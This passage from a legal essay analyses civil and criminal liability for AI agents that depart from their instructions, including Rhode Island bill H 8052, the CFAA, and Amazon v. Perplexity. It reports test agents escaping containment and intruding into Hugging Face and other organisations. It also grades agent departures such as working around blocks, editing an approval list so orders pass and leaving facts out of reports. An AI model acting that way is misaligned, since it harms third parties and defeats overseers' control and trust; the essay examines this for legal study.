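The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), or H 5224, was narrower. It mainly covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train, along with versions derived from them. It protected only people who were not using the system, which fitted Weil's reasoning, since dissatisfied users, unlike strangers, can take their business elsewhere. The 2026 text drops both limits, but a March letter from the Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026), a group of business associations, still describes the bill as protecting non-users.

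The condition about blameless users also changed. Under H 5224, a developer escaped the new liability if the user or an intermediary could reasonably have anticipated the conduct. Under H 8052, the developer escapes only if one of them was negligent. This helps victims because, as stories like Davos spread, almost any user could anticipate that an agent might misbehave, even a user who takes every sensible precaution.

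The defences became more favourable to developers. In 2025 they applied only to the new strict liability, so a victim could still sue the developer for ordinary negligence. In 2026 each became an "absolute defense to liability", including liability under the common law and existing statutes. The defences still refer to a "covered model", a term the new text no longer defines, but a court would probably read it as any AI system.

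Neither version became law. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking pages *HB 5224* (2025) and *SB 358* (2025) show that a House committee held the 2025 bill for further study that February and that the Senate version was held in March. Representatives Carson, Caldwell, Knight and Cotter introduced H 8052 on February 27, 2026, without a Senate counterpart. *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI* (Castro, 2026) lists it among the AI bills that failed that session, although lawmakers passed narrower measures on companion chatbots and AI in mental health treatment. A similar New York bill, the *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (New York State Legislature, 2025), came from Assembly member Alex Bores, who also worked with Weil.

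### Which failures would make the developer pay?

H 8052 applies whether or not an agent departed from its instructions. Ignoring a user's instructions does not always wrong anyone, and an agent can injure a stranger while doing exactly what its user asked.

Suppose a landlord gives an agent the ambiguous instruction to "clear out the storeroom", and the agent has a removal firm take away a tenant's bicycle. A person who disposes of someone else's property can be liable for conversion, a tort that does not require knowing who the owner is, so the agent's conduct might qualify. But if the landlord should have mentioned that tenants kept things there, the landlord was negligent and the new liability does not apply. If the landlord had no reason to think tenants kept things there, the developer could still argue that a careful caretaker would have made the same mistake. Developers would therefore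 probably not pay for many of the losses caused by ambiguous instructions.

Capability failures are harder to classify, because the bill uses the term more narrowly than engineers might. An agent that misreads a smudged invoice, as a careful clerk might, has not been negligent by human standards, and the developer owes nothing. An agent that overwrites a client's only copy of a file without making a backup was also trying to do its job, but a human contractor who did that would probably be negligent, so the developer would have to pay if the user had been careful. The test is therefore the quality of the conduct, not whether the agent was trying to help. Courts apply much the same test to doctors, who are not negligent just because a treatment fails.

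Weil's phishing business is an unauthorised means to an authorised end, so the developer is plainly liable. Liability for the flood is less clear. In the earlier example, the management company had skipped a check that was worth more than it cost. If that negligence led to the heating being off, H 8052 does not help the neighbour. If the company had set a minimum temperature and the agent had found a way around it, the developer would be liable. The neighbour would therefore have a stronger claim against the developer if the company had been more careful, which is a problem for the neighbour if the careless company is also bankrupt. A rival model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, avoids this by allowing courts to hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable.

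The bill does not fit the Davos case well. Heyneman was the user, so only the 2026 version could have helped him. He would have to argue that a human assistant who accepted the sponsorship would have been negligent, that he had not been careless himself, and that a purely financial loss counts as one of the bill's "injuries", which it does not define.

If an agent knowingly departed from its instructions and injured someone, the developer would usually have to pay, provided the user had been careful. Suppose the agent noted that it must never let the flat freeze, then disabled the minimum temperature to drive out the tenant who had complained. A person who did that would have intended at least some harm, and the log would make the presumption very hard to rebut. The recorded rule matters to the neighbour's claim because it shows that the agent had information about the danger, but disobeying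 the company is not itself a wrong against her.

The wording leaves a gap in a case like the Hugging Face intrusion. If OpenAI, which was both user and developer, tested its agents negligently, then their conduct was "a consequence of negligence" by a user, and the new liability would not apply. Hugging Face would lose little, because it could still bring an ordinary claim based on the same negligence.

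### What the human-standard defence leaves

Suppose hospitals use an AI system to read 100,000 scans, and it misses 300 tumours. A competent radiologist would have missed 240 of them. If the hospitals used the system properly and the delayed diagnoses injured the patients, the developer would be liable for the other 60. The developer should not avoid that liability by showing that the system misses fewer tumours on average than radiologists do. A surgeon with an excellent record is still negligent if she botches one operation. The bill applies the human standard to the function the system was performing when the injury occurred.

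So the defence does not cover conduct that falls below the standard of a careful person, or deliberate wrongs such as fraud, which no profession's standard of care permits. This is close to an employer's vicarious liability. Rose (2026), who testified for H 8052, compares AI vendors with companies that must answer for their human employees. Vicarious liability requires a wrongdoer whose conduct a court can judge, and the bill supplies one when software does the work. Courts are unlikely to go this far by themselves. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports law professor Ryan Calo's view that courts are generally unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law.

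Because the defence is absolute, H 8052 would also take away some victims' negligence claims. Suppose the developer had discovered a flaw that made its system miss one type of tumour, and had not bothered to install a cheap fix. Today, a patient whose tumour the system missed could argue that the developer was negligent. H 8052 would bar that claim if an ordinary radiologist would have missed the tumour too, because the system would have met the human standard. Under the 2025 version, the patient could still have sued for negligence.

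The capability-failure defence has a similar effect. It applies only when the system's conduct would not be a tort or crime if a person had done it, and the bill's main rule does not make the developer liable in that case. The defence therefore matters only for claims under other law. Limiting both defences to the new strict liability, as in 2025, would remove the problem without weakening Weil's argument.

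### The objections from business

The Rhode Island Business Coalition argues that a model's original developer has little or no control over how others use it, and that deployers are often better placed to understand the risks and monitor the results. That is a good reason to make careless deployers pay, and the bill leaves them liable under existing law. The bill's new rule applies only when neither the deployer nor the user was negligent. In those cases, the most promising way to prevent injuries is often to change the model, which its developer is best placed to do. The coalition's objection is stronger when a careful deployer connects a general-purpose model to something its developer never had a chance to test, such as a boiler.

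TechNet (2026), a technology trade association, adds that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer could be liable for a stranger's version that it knew nothing about. It would escape the new liability if the stranger had modified the model negligently, but not if the stranger had been careful. A developer that gives a model away also has no revenue to pay damages with and cannot recall every copy. This objection is largely right about the 2026 text, which could apply to a student who fine-tunes a small model and posts it online. The revised European directive avoids this problem by exempting non-commercial open-source software.

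Restoring a size limit would help, but business groups have not agreed on one. In its letter on the 2025 bill, TechNet called the $100 million threshold arbitrary and likely to become outdated (Gilrein, 2025). After the threshold was dropped, a company that buys consumer debts argued in *Memorandum in Opposition to Rhode Island HB 8052* (Wayland, 2026) that the bill should cover only high-risk applications, such as frontier models.

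TechNet also objects to the presumption of mental state. It argues that AI systems produce outputs from statistical patterns and have no intent, knowledge or purpose, so the presumption has no meaningful connection to how they work. Kevin Frazier, writing in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), adds that the presumption would make cases much easier to win. But juries cannot observe a person's intent directly either. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, note that courts have long inferred intent from patterns of conduct. This inference doesn't require believing that software has a mind. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that the law can treat AI conduct as intentional for a particular purpose without giving the system any legal status.

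A better version of TechNet's point is that language models make some mistakes that people almost never make innocently. A person who reads a crash report and then writes "no accidents" is probably lying, but a model may have made a mistake. The presumption would treat that mistake as fraud unless the developer proved otherwise, perhaps by showing that the model had also invented crashes for undamaged vans, which a dishonest salesman would have no reason to do. That burden seems fair, because the developer can run such tests and the buyer cannot. Evidence about what agents represent or pursue may eventually make the inference more accurate.

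TechNet argues that liability regardless of care removes the incentive to invest in safety. Weil's account of incentives is more convincing, because a developer that prevents an injury does not have to pay for it. TechNet also worries about causation, since training data, fine-tuning and user inputs all affect what a model does. But H 8052 only requires a victim to connect the injury to the system's conduct. Tracing the injury to a particular development decision is a problem for negligence claims, which TechNet would prefer to keep. The article *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes strict liability for all AI harms, but H 8052 is much narrower than that because it excludes harm from conduct that would be lawful if a person did it.

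TechNet's complaint that the human standard is unworkable for general-purpose models is partly justified. A model can perform thousands of functions, but a court needs the standard only for the one it was performing when it caused the injury. Courts can manage this when the job is selling a van or reading a scan, but it is harder when no human does the job. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) points out that agents may soon copy themselves, talk to hundreds of people at once and erase their own memories. Jurors would then have to imagine a person doing things no person could do. O'Keefe would sometimes prefer to impose legal duties on AI agents directly, so that lawmakers could write rules for conduct with no human equivalent.

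Yao would judge the system's design instead of comparing the agent's conduct with a person's. Under this approach, a developer has taken reasonable care if its system is built to enforce safeguards such as confirmation before a risky step. Yao argues that most judges and jurors lack the machine-learning expertise to assess whether an AI's outputs were reasonable. This seems doubtful for a lie about a van, which jurors can assess without knowing anything about neural networks. They would probably need more expert help to decide whether the developer's training and safeguards were adequate. But when an agent manages the heating in 10,000 flats at once, its design may be easier to judge than its conduct.

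## Can people or companies be guilty of a crime that their agent committed?

Rhode Island's bill would have let a jury presume what an AI agent knew, but only to decide who pays damages. Prosecutors can't rely on such a presumption. To convict anyone of a serious crime, they must usually prove that a person, or a company acting through one, had the state of mind the crime requires. That is easy if someone told the agent to steal, but if it stole although nobody wanted it to, a conviction may be impossible, depending on how the offence is worded.

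### Four grades of guilty mind

American lawyers usually take their vocabulary from the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962. Many states have borrowed from it, though federal statutes often use other terms. The Code has four grades of mens rea. For a result, such as a death, they are:

- *purpose*: causing the result is the person's "conscious object";
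- *knowledge*: the person is aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause the result;
- *recklessness*: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of the result, which is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in that situation;
- *negligence*: the person should be aware of such a risk but is not, and failing to notice it is a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take.

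Crimes also depend on conduct and circumstances, such as whether a computer's owner has refused access. People act knowingly if they are aware of what they are doing and aware that the circumstance exists. They act purposely if they mean to engage in the conduct and are aware of the circumstance, or believe or hope that it exists. Here, recklessness and negligence concern the risk that the circumstance exists.

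Suppose a landlord puts an AI agent in charge of a building's heating, and a bedridden tenant dies after the boiler has been off for a week in January. If the landlord told the agent to turn off the boiler because he wanted her dead, he acted with purpose. If he gave the order only to save gas but was aware that she would almost certainly die, he acted with knowledge. The Code treats both as murder.

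Suppose instead that the landlord never told the agent to turn the boiler off. An engineer had warned him that the agent had already done so on two freezing nights, but he left it in charge because a fix would cost a week's rent. He was reckless, which makes the death manslaughter. If nobody had warned him and he never thought about the danger, he might be guilty of negligent homicide, but only if his failure to consider it was gross. A landlord who skipped a check that was worth slightly more than it cost could owe damages without being guilty of a crime.

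Homicide is unusual in having a version for every grade of fault. Fraud and theft generally require at least knowledge, so a careless landlord could face prison if their agent killed a tenant, but probably not if it defrauded one.

Even when a crime requires only recklessness, prosecutors have struggled to prove it against manufacturers. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for criminal lawyers, describes Indiana's prosecution of Ford for reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. Prosecutors argued that executives knew about the design flaw but preferred to save money, and the jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. They charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a television show, and she later pleaded guilty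 to endangerment.

The evidence was stronger in *People v. Knoller* (2007). Marjorie Knoller kept two large dogs that had been out of control or threatened people and other dogs about 30 times. She ignored advice to muzzle them, admitted that she was not strong enough to hold them, and kept walking them through her apartment building until they killed a neighbour. California's highest court held that a murder conviction required her to know that she was endangering human life, but did not require her to know that death was highly probable. A developer that ignored repeated warnings about one particular dangerous behaviour would be more like Knoller than Ford.

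### Guilt for what someone else did

People can be guilty of crimes they did not physically carry out. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) retells an old English case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and gave the rest to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder, but his wife was not, because she didn't know about the poison. Lawyers call someone in her position an innocent agent.

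An AI agent is not a person, so it cannot strictly be an innocent agent, but a court hardly needs the doctrine of innocent agency to convict someone who tells an AI agent to empty a stranger's bank account. That user has a guilty mind and has used a tool to steal, much like a burglar with a crowbar. If the user asked only for help with a budget and the agent chose theft as a way to balance it, the user had no guilty mind, so the doctrine would not make the user guilty of the theft.

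A person who aids and abets someone else's crime is guilty of it too. Under federal law, the helper must generally take some active step to further the crime and must want it to succeed. Knowing that criminals use a service is not enough. Officers of Backpage, a classified-advertising site, went to prison after staff rewrote prostitution ads and coached advertisers on getting them past moderators. Prosecutors dropped their case against FedEx four days into its trial, although the indictment alleged that officials had repeatedly warned the company about the illegal online pharmacies whose drugs it delivered. FedEx had given the pharmacies the same service as its other customers. Just Security expects most developers of general-purpose models to benefit from this distinction between active help and ordinary service, and quotes a Justice Department official who said in 2025 that "merely writing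 code, without ill-intent, is not a crime".

When an AI agent departs from its instructions, a charge of aiding and abetting against its user or developer fails because they did not want the crime to succeed. There may also be no guilty person for them to have helped.

A court can treat wilful blindness as knowledge. Under the test the US Supreme Court set out in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The company in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to look for patents without telling him about the copying. A sales manager would probably meet the test too if she strongly suspects that an AI agent is logging in to a competitor's database and has the agent's logs deleted before anyone reads them. Having heard that agents sometimes misbehave would not be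 enough.

Companies have no minds, so American courts attribute their employees' crimes to them. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld a railway's conviction for illegal rebates arranged by one of its managers. For the company to be guilty, the employee must have acted within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company, but senior executives need not have known. English law has traditionally been narrower, requiring that the guilty state of mind belong to someone senior enough to represent the company's "controlling mind and will".

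An article on Mondaq, a website that republishes lawyers' commentary, applies this rule to the example of a struggling hospital. The hospital tells an AI agent to prepare bills for the government, maximise receipts and obey the law. After several months the agent starts choosing billing codes that overstate the treatment patients received, and the hospital keeps the money. Federal healthcare fraud carries up to ten years in prison, but requires someone to act "knowingly and willfully". No employee acted that way, so on a conventional reading the hospital is not guilty either.

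Treating the AI agent as an employee would not easily close this gap, because a court would have to attribute criminal intent to software and find a way to prove it. Just Security nevertheless predicts that companies will increasingly face this kind of liability as they let AI make decisions, and that courts will then ask whether the agent acted within the scope of its "employment".

If a billing manager discovered the false codes and let the agent continue because the money was useful, the manager would know about each new false bill, and the hospital could then be guilty through the manager. A prosecutor should therefore look at what people did after the first warning, as well as what they intended when they switched the agent on.

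### Krook's criminal masterminds

Krook tests criminal law with hypothetical agents that hire people to do physical work. Agents can already hire people this way. On a platform called RentAHuman, one advertised for someone to bring its user a Pepsi in Barcelona. Krook calls the people who take such jobs "taskers", and considers the guilt of the user, agent, developer and tasker in five scenarios.

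In the first case, the agent departs from its instructions. A user asks it to "make me lots of money", and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people to establish the company and run its meetings. The user returns weeks later and is shocked to find the scheme. Krook concludes that the user and developer are not guilty because neither intended or foresaw it. A person the agent hired would be guilty only if they knew enough about the scheme, and someone who just booked a meeting room probably knew nothing.

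The second scenario is easy because the user deliberately has the agent plan a bank robbery. The other three involve, respectively, a user nobody can identify, several users who each know only part of what is happening, and a network in which agents instruct other agents. In these cases someone may well be guilty, but investigators may be unable to find them or prove what they knew.

Krook assesses whether each of four parties would be guilty in five scenarios, which gives 20 outcomes. The party is clearly guilty in one and not guilty in nine, while the other ten depend on facts such as what the party knew. These figures exaggerate the gap in criminal liability, because five of the nine concern the AI agent itself, which cannot be guilty in any scenario. A better measure is the number of scenarios in which nobody is clearly guilty, which is four of the five. Someone might still have to pay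 in those scenarios, because victims could sue.

According to Krook, a user whose agent commits a more serious crime than requested will generally be guilty of that crime if it is of the same kind as the one requested and the user foresaw it as possible. This was the English rule under *Chan Wing-Siu* (1985), but the UK Supreme Court abandoned it in *R v Jogee* (2016). Foresight is now only evidence from which a jury may infer that the defendant intended to help. If a user asked for a burglary and the agent committed an armed robbery, convicting the user of the robbery would therefore be harder than Krook suggests.

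### Intentional access and reckless damage

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American hacking statute, combines different mental states in a single offence. Section 1030(a)(2) makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or beyond what was authorised, and obtain information. Section 1030(a)(5)(B) applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer (almost any computer connected to the internet) without authorisation and thereby "recklessly causes damage".

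The second offence covers reckless damage, but only if the access was intentional. A burglar who breaks into a shop and carelessly knocks over a heater has entered intentionally and started a fire recklessly. A driver who leaves the handbrake off on a hill may be just as reckless if the car rolls through the shop window, but has not broken in. A laboratory whose agents escape from a test when nobody wanted them to is more like the driver.

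*United States v. Morris* (1991) is the closest precedent. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another by exploiting security flaws and guessing passwords. He wanted it to spread unnoticed and had tried to limit the copying, but it multiplied much faster than he expected and crashed computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres. Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he intended the damage. A federal appeals court held that the word "intentionally" in the law at the time applied to accessing the computers, not to causing damage. He received probation, community service and a fine of $10,050.

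The case is good authority that a person can access a computer through a program that runs on its own, because Morris never typed a command into most of the computers he was guilty of accessing. Intent is still required. Morris had it because he wrote his program to enter computers he had no permission to use, and the only thing he didn't expect was how much damage it would do.

Lawyers revisited *Morris* after the Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026, and again when Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into three organisations' systems during security tests. In *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, of the law firm Ballard Spahr, argue that a company could be liable under the recklessness provision, noting that OpenAI had deliberately reduced its models' safeguards, asked them to exploit software vulnerabilities, and left one indirect connection to the outside world.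 They also cite *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), in which a court allowed a CFAA claim over a remote software update that had unintentionally damaged a car's system.

These facts are good evidence of recklessness about what the agents might do, but they don't show that anyone at OpenAI intended to access Hugging Face. By contrast, Porsche sent its update to the car on purpose, and Morris deliberately sent his program into other people's computers. The theory by Cohen and colleagues therefore requires a court to treat setting a hacking agent loose as intentional access to whatever it eventually enters, which no court has done.

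Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) is more cautious. It says that if a user tells an agent to hack someone, the user's intent is enough. If the instructions are vague and the agent is known to be good at hacking, a court might ask whether the intrusion was so foreseeable that deploying the agent amounted to knowing participation. Deliberately avoiding questions about the agent's methods would strengthen the case that it did. If neither the developer nor the operator could reasonably have anticipated the intrusion, criminal intent is much harder to prove, though ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could change that.

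According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), most commentators doubted that either company had violated the CFAA, because no human had decided to break in. The article adds that there was little real damage. This may matter under the recklessness provision, because the statute defines damage as impairment of data or systems, and copying a file does not obviously impair either.

Anthropic's incidents present a further difficulty for prosecutors, because even a court willing to attribute intent to software might find none there. A configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet, but some prompts told the models that everything around them was simulated. A human security tester who believed that would not have intended to enter a real company's computer without permission.

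President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, a few weeks before these incidents. It directs the Attorney General to give priority to enforcing the CFAA against people who use AI to break into computers or damage them. The order expressly includes people who have AI agents take data illegally for an unlawful purpose. The order may lead prosecutors to investigate more of these cases, but it cannot change what they have to prove. Its wording is also a better fit for someone who uses an agent to hack than for someone who loses control of one.

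Nobody appears to have been criminally charged because an AI agent departed from its instructions. At the end of July 2026, the law firm Alston & Bird knew of no case on criminal liability for autonomous hacking under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and California's November action against OpenAI is a civil suit. TechCrunch, quoted by Techdirt, suggested that prosecutors might be more interested if the agents had attacked critical infrastructure or had come from a Chinese company. They may be, but neither fact would supply the missing intent.

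Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the basic offence in section 1 requires an intention to secure unauthorised access, so careless design or containment is not enough. Section 3 covers recklessness about impairing a computer, but the defendant must also know that the act is unauthorised, and a laboratory that thinks its agents are safely contained does not know that they are attacking anyone.

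### When the user says yes and the platform says no

An agent can also do what its user wants on a website whose owner has banned the agent. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional shopping assistant. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store. Perplexity let customers send the assistant there anyway, and declined to label the assistant's web traffic, which would have made it easy to block. Amazon sued in November 2025.

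The most relevant precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform could revoke a third party's access even if users had shared their passwords, and that continuing after a formal demand to stop violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In March 2026 a district judge applied that rule to Perplexity and ordered it to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order during the appeal.

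At the hearing in June, one judge suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Another asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a court report on Stockopedia.

On August 4 the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction against Perplexity's AI shopping assistant because it found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all. It did not decide whether a user's permission overrides a platform's refusal. As Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions about where to go next. Only the browser, running on the user's machine, communicates with Amazon. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges read that as referring to a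 person. They considered the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the person accessing Amazon was the user. Amazon's claim under California's hacking statute failed for the same reason.

*Power Ventures* therefore remains good law. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) warns that the result could be different for an agent that contacts a website directly from its deployer's servers. That distinction follows from a statute about access to computers, though it is an odd one, since a shopper who asks for toilet paper doesn't know or care which computer sends the request. It also makes one part of the Hugging Face case easier, because OpenAI was running the agents itself and there was no separate user to whom a court could attribute the access. Establishing intent would still be difficult.

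The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users criminals for shopping with an AI browser. Yet the ruling identifies those users as the ones who access Amazon. The law professor Eric Goldman, in a comment on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against those users. The judges did not answer that question, but noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

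Suppose a user tells Perplexity's assistant to stay off Amazon, and it shops there anyway. Under the court's reasoning, only the user could be said to have accessed the site, and the user did not do so intentionally, so neither the user nor Perplexity would have violated the CFAA. The ruling is limited to hacking statutes and this product's design, and the court expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort.

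Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, writes that Amazon is now relying on contract law rather than hacking law. Amazon did the same when it blocked Meta's Muse agent that week, showing shoppers a notice that unauthorised agents violate conditions the shoppers had agreed to. But if Amazon proved that Perplexity's servers had contacted its own directly, the August ruling would lose its main factual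 basis.

### Punishing the risk itself

Lawmakers could respond to the missing intent by creating an offence that doesn't require it. Mishcon de Reya asks whether it should be a crime to recklessly or negligently release a system capable of causing real-world cyber harm. If the offence required recklessness, prosecutors would have to prove that someone consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the system would break into other people's computers, but not that anyone wanted it to.

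Endangerment offences already work this way. Under the Model Penal Code, it is a misdemeanour to recklessly put another person in danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody is hurt. The backup driver in Tempe pleaded guilty to Arizona's version. But these offences cover physical danger to people, so they usually wouldn't cover an agent that might steal data or money. Legislators would have to decide which other dangers are serious enough to criminalise.

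The OpenAI test shows how such an offence might apply. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards and given them a hacking task, and California alleges that the company ignored signs of earlier escapes. If that is true, a jury could find that it knew about the risk. In its defence, OpenAI could point out that it had isolated the test except for one connection, and that the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw. It could also argue that the risk was justifiable because developers need to find out how well their models can hack before criminals do.

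If an offence requires recklessness, a company's own records can be used against it. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document the risks and containment measures before they reduce any safeguards. A thorough record can show that a company acted responsibly, but it also proves that the company knew about the danger. A company that never considered the danger is at most negligent, so the offence doesn't cover it unless it avoided the subject on purpose, which would be wilful blindness. This gap is one argument for making gross negligence a crime as well.

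Other proposals go further. The Mondaq article suggests that legislatures could lower the required mental state to negligence for some crimes or remove it. It cites the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which already lets courts convict executives of food and drug misdemeanours that they neither committed nor knew about. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 over rats in a warehouse. Krook would make users and taskers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and developers strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks. Knowingly bypassing an agent's safeguards would be a separate offence that requires intent.

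Strict criminal liability punishes people for bad luck. Suppose 100 laboratories run the same hacking test with equal care, and each has a 1% chance that an undiscovered flaw will let its agents escape. On average, one laboratory will be guilty of a crime, although all 100 behaved in the same way. Making that laboratory pay for the damage is reasonable, since otherwise the victim would have to. Sending its director to prison is much harder to defend, and the Mondaq article cites American decisions that generally forbid imprisonment without some personal blame. Krook's rule could be especially harsh on users, because once it is common knowledge that agents overstep their instructions, a user who took every sensible precaution could still be guilty of a crime.

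An endangerment offence avoids this problem because it applies equally to all 100 laboratories. They are guilty if and only if the test was reckless, whether or not anything escaped.

But an offence that covers tests in which nothing went wrong could discourage testing, including the tests that reveal whether a model is dangerous. It could also discourage companies from examining their own records, because their lawyers might advise against it if each discovery could lead to a prosecution. Anthropic found its three intrusions by reviewing old test transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure, and two of the three organisations had not noticed anything. A defence for developers that contain their tests carefully and promptly report any escape would reduce these risks, while still allowing prosecutors to pursue a company that, like Knoller, kept going after dozens of warnings.

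## Can criminal law's states of mind grade an agent's own departures?

A liability rule could grade an AI agent's departures from its instructions by state of mind, much as criminal law grades killings. The grades would run from an honest misreading of an instruction to a knowing departure. The agent would not be a defendant, but the grade of its departure would help decide what a developer, deployer or user owes, or whether a model should stay in service.

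### Four grades and the evidence for them

Suppose a bakery tells its purchasing agent to buy flour only from suppliers on an approved list, and the agent buys two tonnes from a company that is not on it. The purchase is a departure on any view. The Model Penal Code's four grades, with a row for no fault at all, would separate the possible explanations like this:

| Grade | What the agent did | Evidence that would support the grade |
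|---|---|---|
| No fault | Took the seller for an approved company with an almost identical name | A careful clerk with the same files makes the same mistake |
| Negligence | Never opened the list | The log contains no lookup, although the list was one tool call away and comparable agents consult it |
| Recklessness | Noted that the seller might not be approved, then ordered anyway | A recorded doubt, a cheap check that the agent skipped, and no question to the bakery |
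| Knowledge | Recorded that the seller was not approved, then ordered because the flour was cheap | The rule restated just before the order, a workaround for a block, or a report to the bakery that leaves out the seller's name |
| Purpose | Set out to defeat the approval rule | The agent edits the list so that later orders will pass, which this order did not require |

One departure can involve different states of mind, as with the hacking offences. The bakery's agent may know that the seller is not on the list but have no idea that the flour is contaminated. It has then knowingly departed from its instructions, but has been at most negligent about the harm to customers who fall ill.

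Purpose will probably be rare, because an agent usually breaks a rule to get its task done and has no other reason to break it. Negligence and recklessness may be the hardest to tell apart, because an agent that wrote down a doubt looks reckless and one that wrote nothing looks negligent, even if both had processed the same information.

### Intent without a mind

Software may have no states of mind to grade. Gervais and Nay answer that legal intent has always been a tool for assigning responsibility, not a description of anyone's inner life. In their account, intent in contract law separates promises a court will enforce from jokes and small talk. In criminal law it sorts wrongdoers by how much punishment they deserve. In tort it marks conduct that justifies wider liability, fewer defences and sometimes punitive damages.

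In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), about a man who had taken spent bomb casings from a government range, the Supreme Court held that theft requires criminal intent but accepted that juries ordinarily infer it from the circumstances. Courts also impute intent. They attribute one employee's state of mind to a company, and some have added together what several employees knew. The law also treats someone who shoots at one person and hits another as having meant to hit the second.

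These examples support much of the argument, but each involves a human mind. A jury infers what Morissette was thinking, the law attributes employees' states of mind to their company, and the majority in *Quoine* looked for the programmer's knowledge. Grading an agent's departure would mean attributing a state of mind that no human had. Gervais and Nay accept this in civil cases but reject it for criminal punishment, because no one can meaningfully blame or sanction an AI system.

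They propose that courts consider five factors: how much initiative the system took, whether it kept to a goal despite obstacles, whether its design induced people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and where the firm deployed it. The first two are evidence about the agent's behaviour. The other three are reasons to hold a firm responsible more readily, and they would distort a grade of the agent's departure. If two copies of an agent made the same mistake for the same reason, one in a hospital and one in a garden centre, the hospital's copy would be treated as closer to having "intended" it. That may be a sensible way to decide who pays, but it does not distinguish an agent that misread its instructions from one that knowingly departed from them.

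### Fifty trials without a change of goal

Gervais and Nay tested the second factor by asking an AI agent to build a working server that accepted requests from other programs and had a login system. They sabotaged the work by withholding software the agent needed, denying it access to files, having another program occupy the connection it tried to use, and corrupting its settings halfway through. They randomly varied the order and severity of these failures over 50 trials, and logged the agent's intermediate reasoning along with its actions.

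The agent kept the same goal in all 50 trials. It rarely repeated a command that had failed, and usually tried another approach, sometimes in a different programming language. When it gave up, it named the obstacle and did not pass off an easier task as the one it had been given. Trials with all four kinds of failure succeeded more often than the mild ones, apparently because small repairs could not work and the agent had to start over with a new design.

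Courts treat this sort of adaptation as a sign of purpose. A man who tries a door, then a window, then a skylight probably means to get into the house. So the experiment is reasonable evidence that an agent's actions can be organised around an objective, which is enough to reject the idea that everything it does is a random malfunction.

But it reveals little about departures, because every obstacle was a technical fault and none was a prohibition. An agent that works around a missing file is doing what its user wants, while one that works around "do not use this database" is departing from its instructions, yet the two could score the same for persistence. Persistence alone also doesn't establish a state of mind, since a satnav persists when it recalculates after each wrong turn. To learn about knowing departures, the researchers would have had to block the route with a rule and record whether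 the agent stopped, asked or went around it.

The experiments also covered only one kind of task, and if the true rate of goal-switching were 6%, 50 independent trials would still produce no switches about one time in 20. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, built and ran the experiments and first evaluated the results with little human steering. Gervais and Nay present that as further evidence of autonomy, but it is also a reason for somebody else to repeat the work. If the result holds, it suggests that unauthorised means will be a more common problem than the substituted objectives that Yao treats as frolics.

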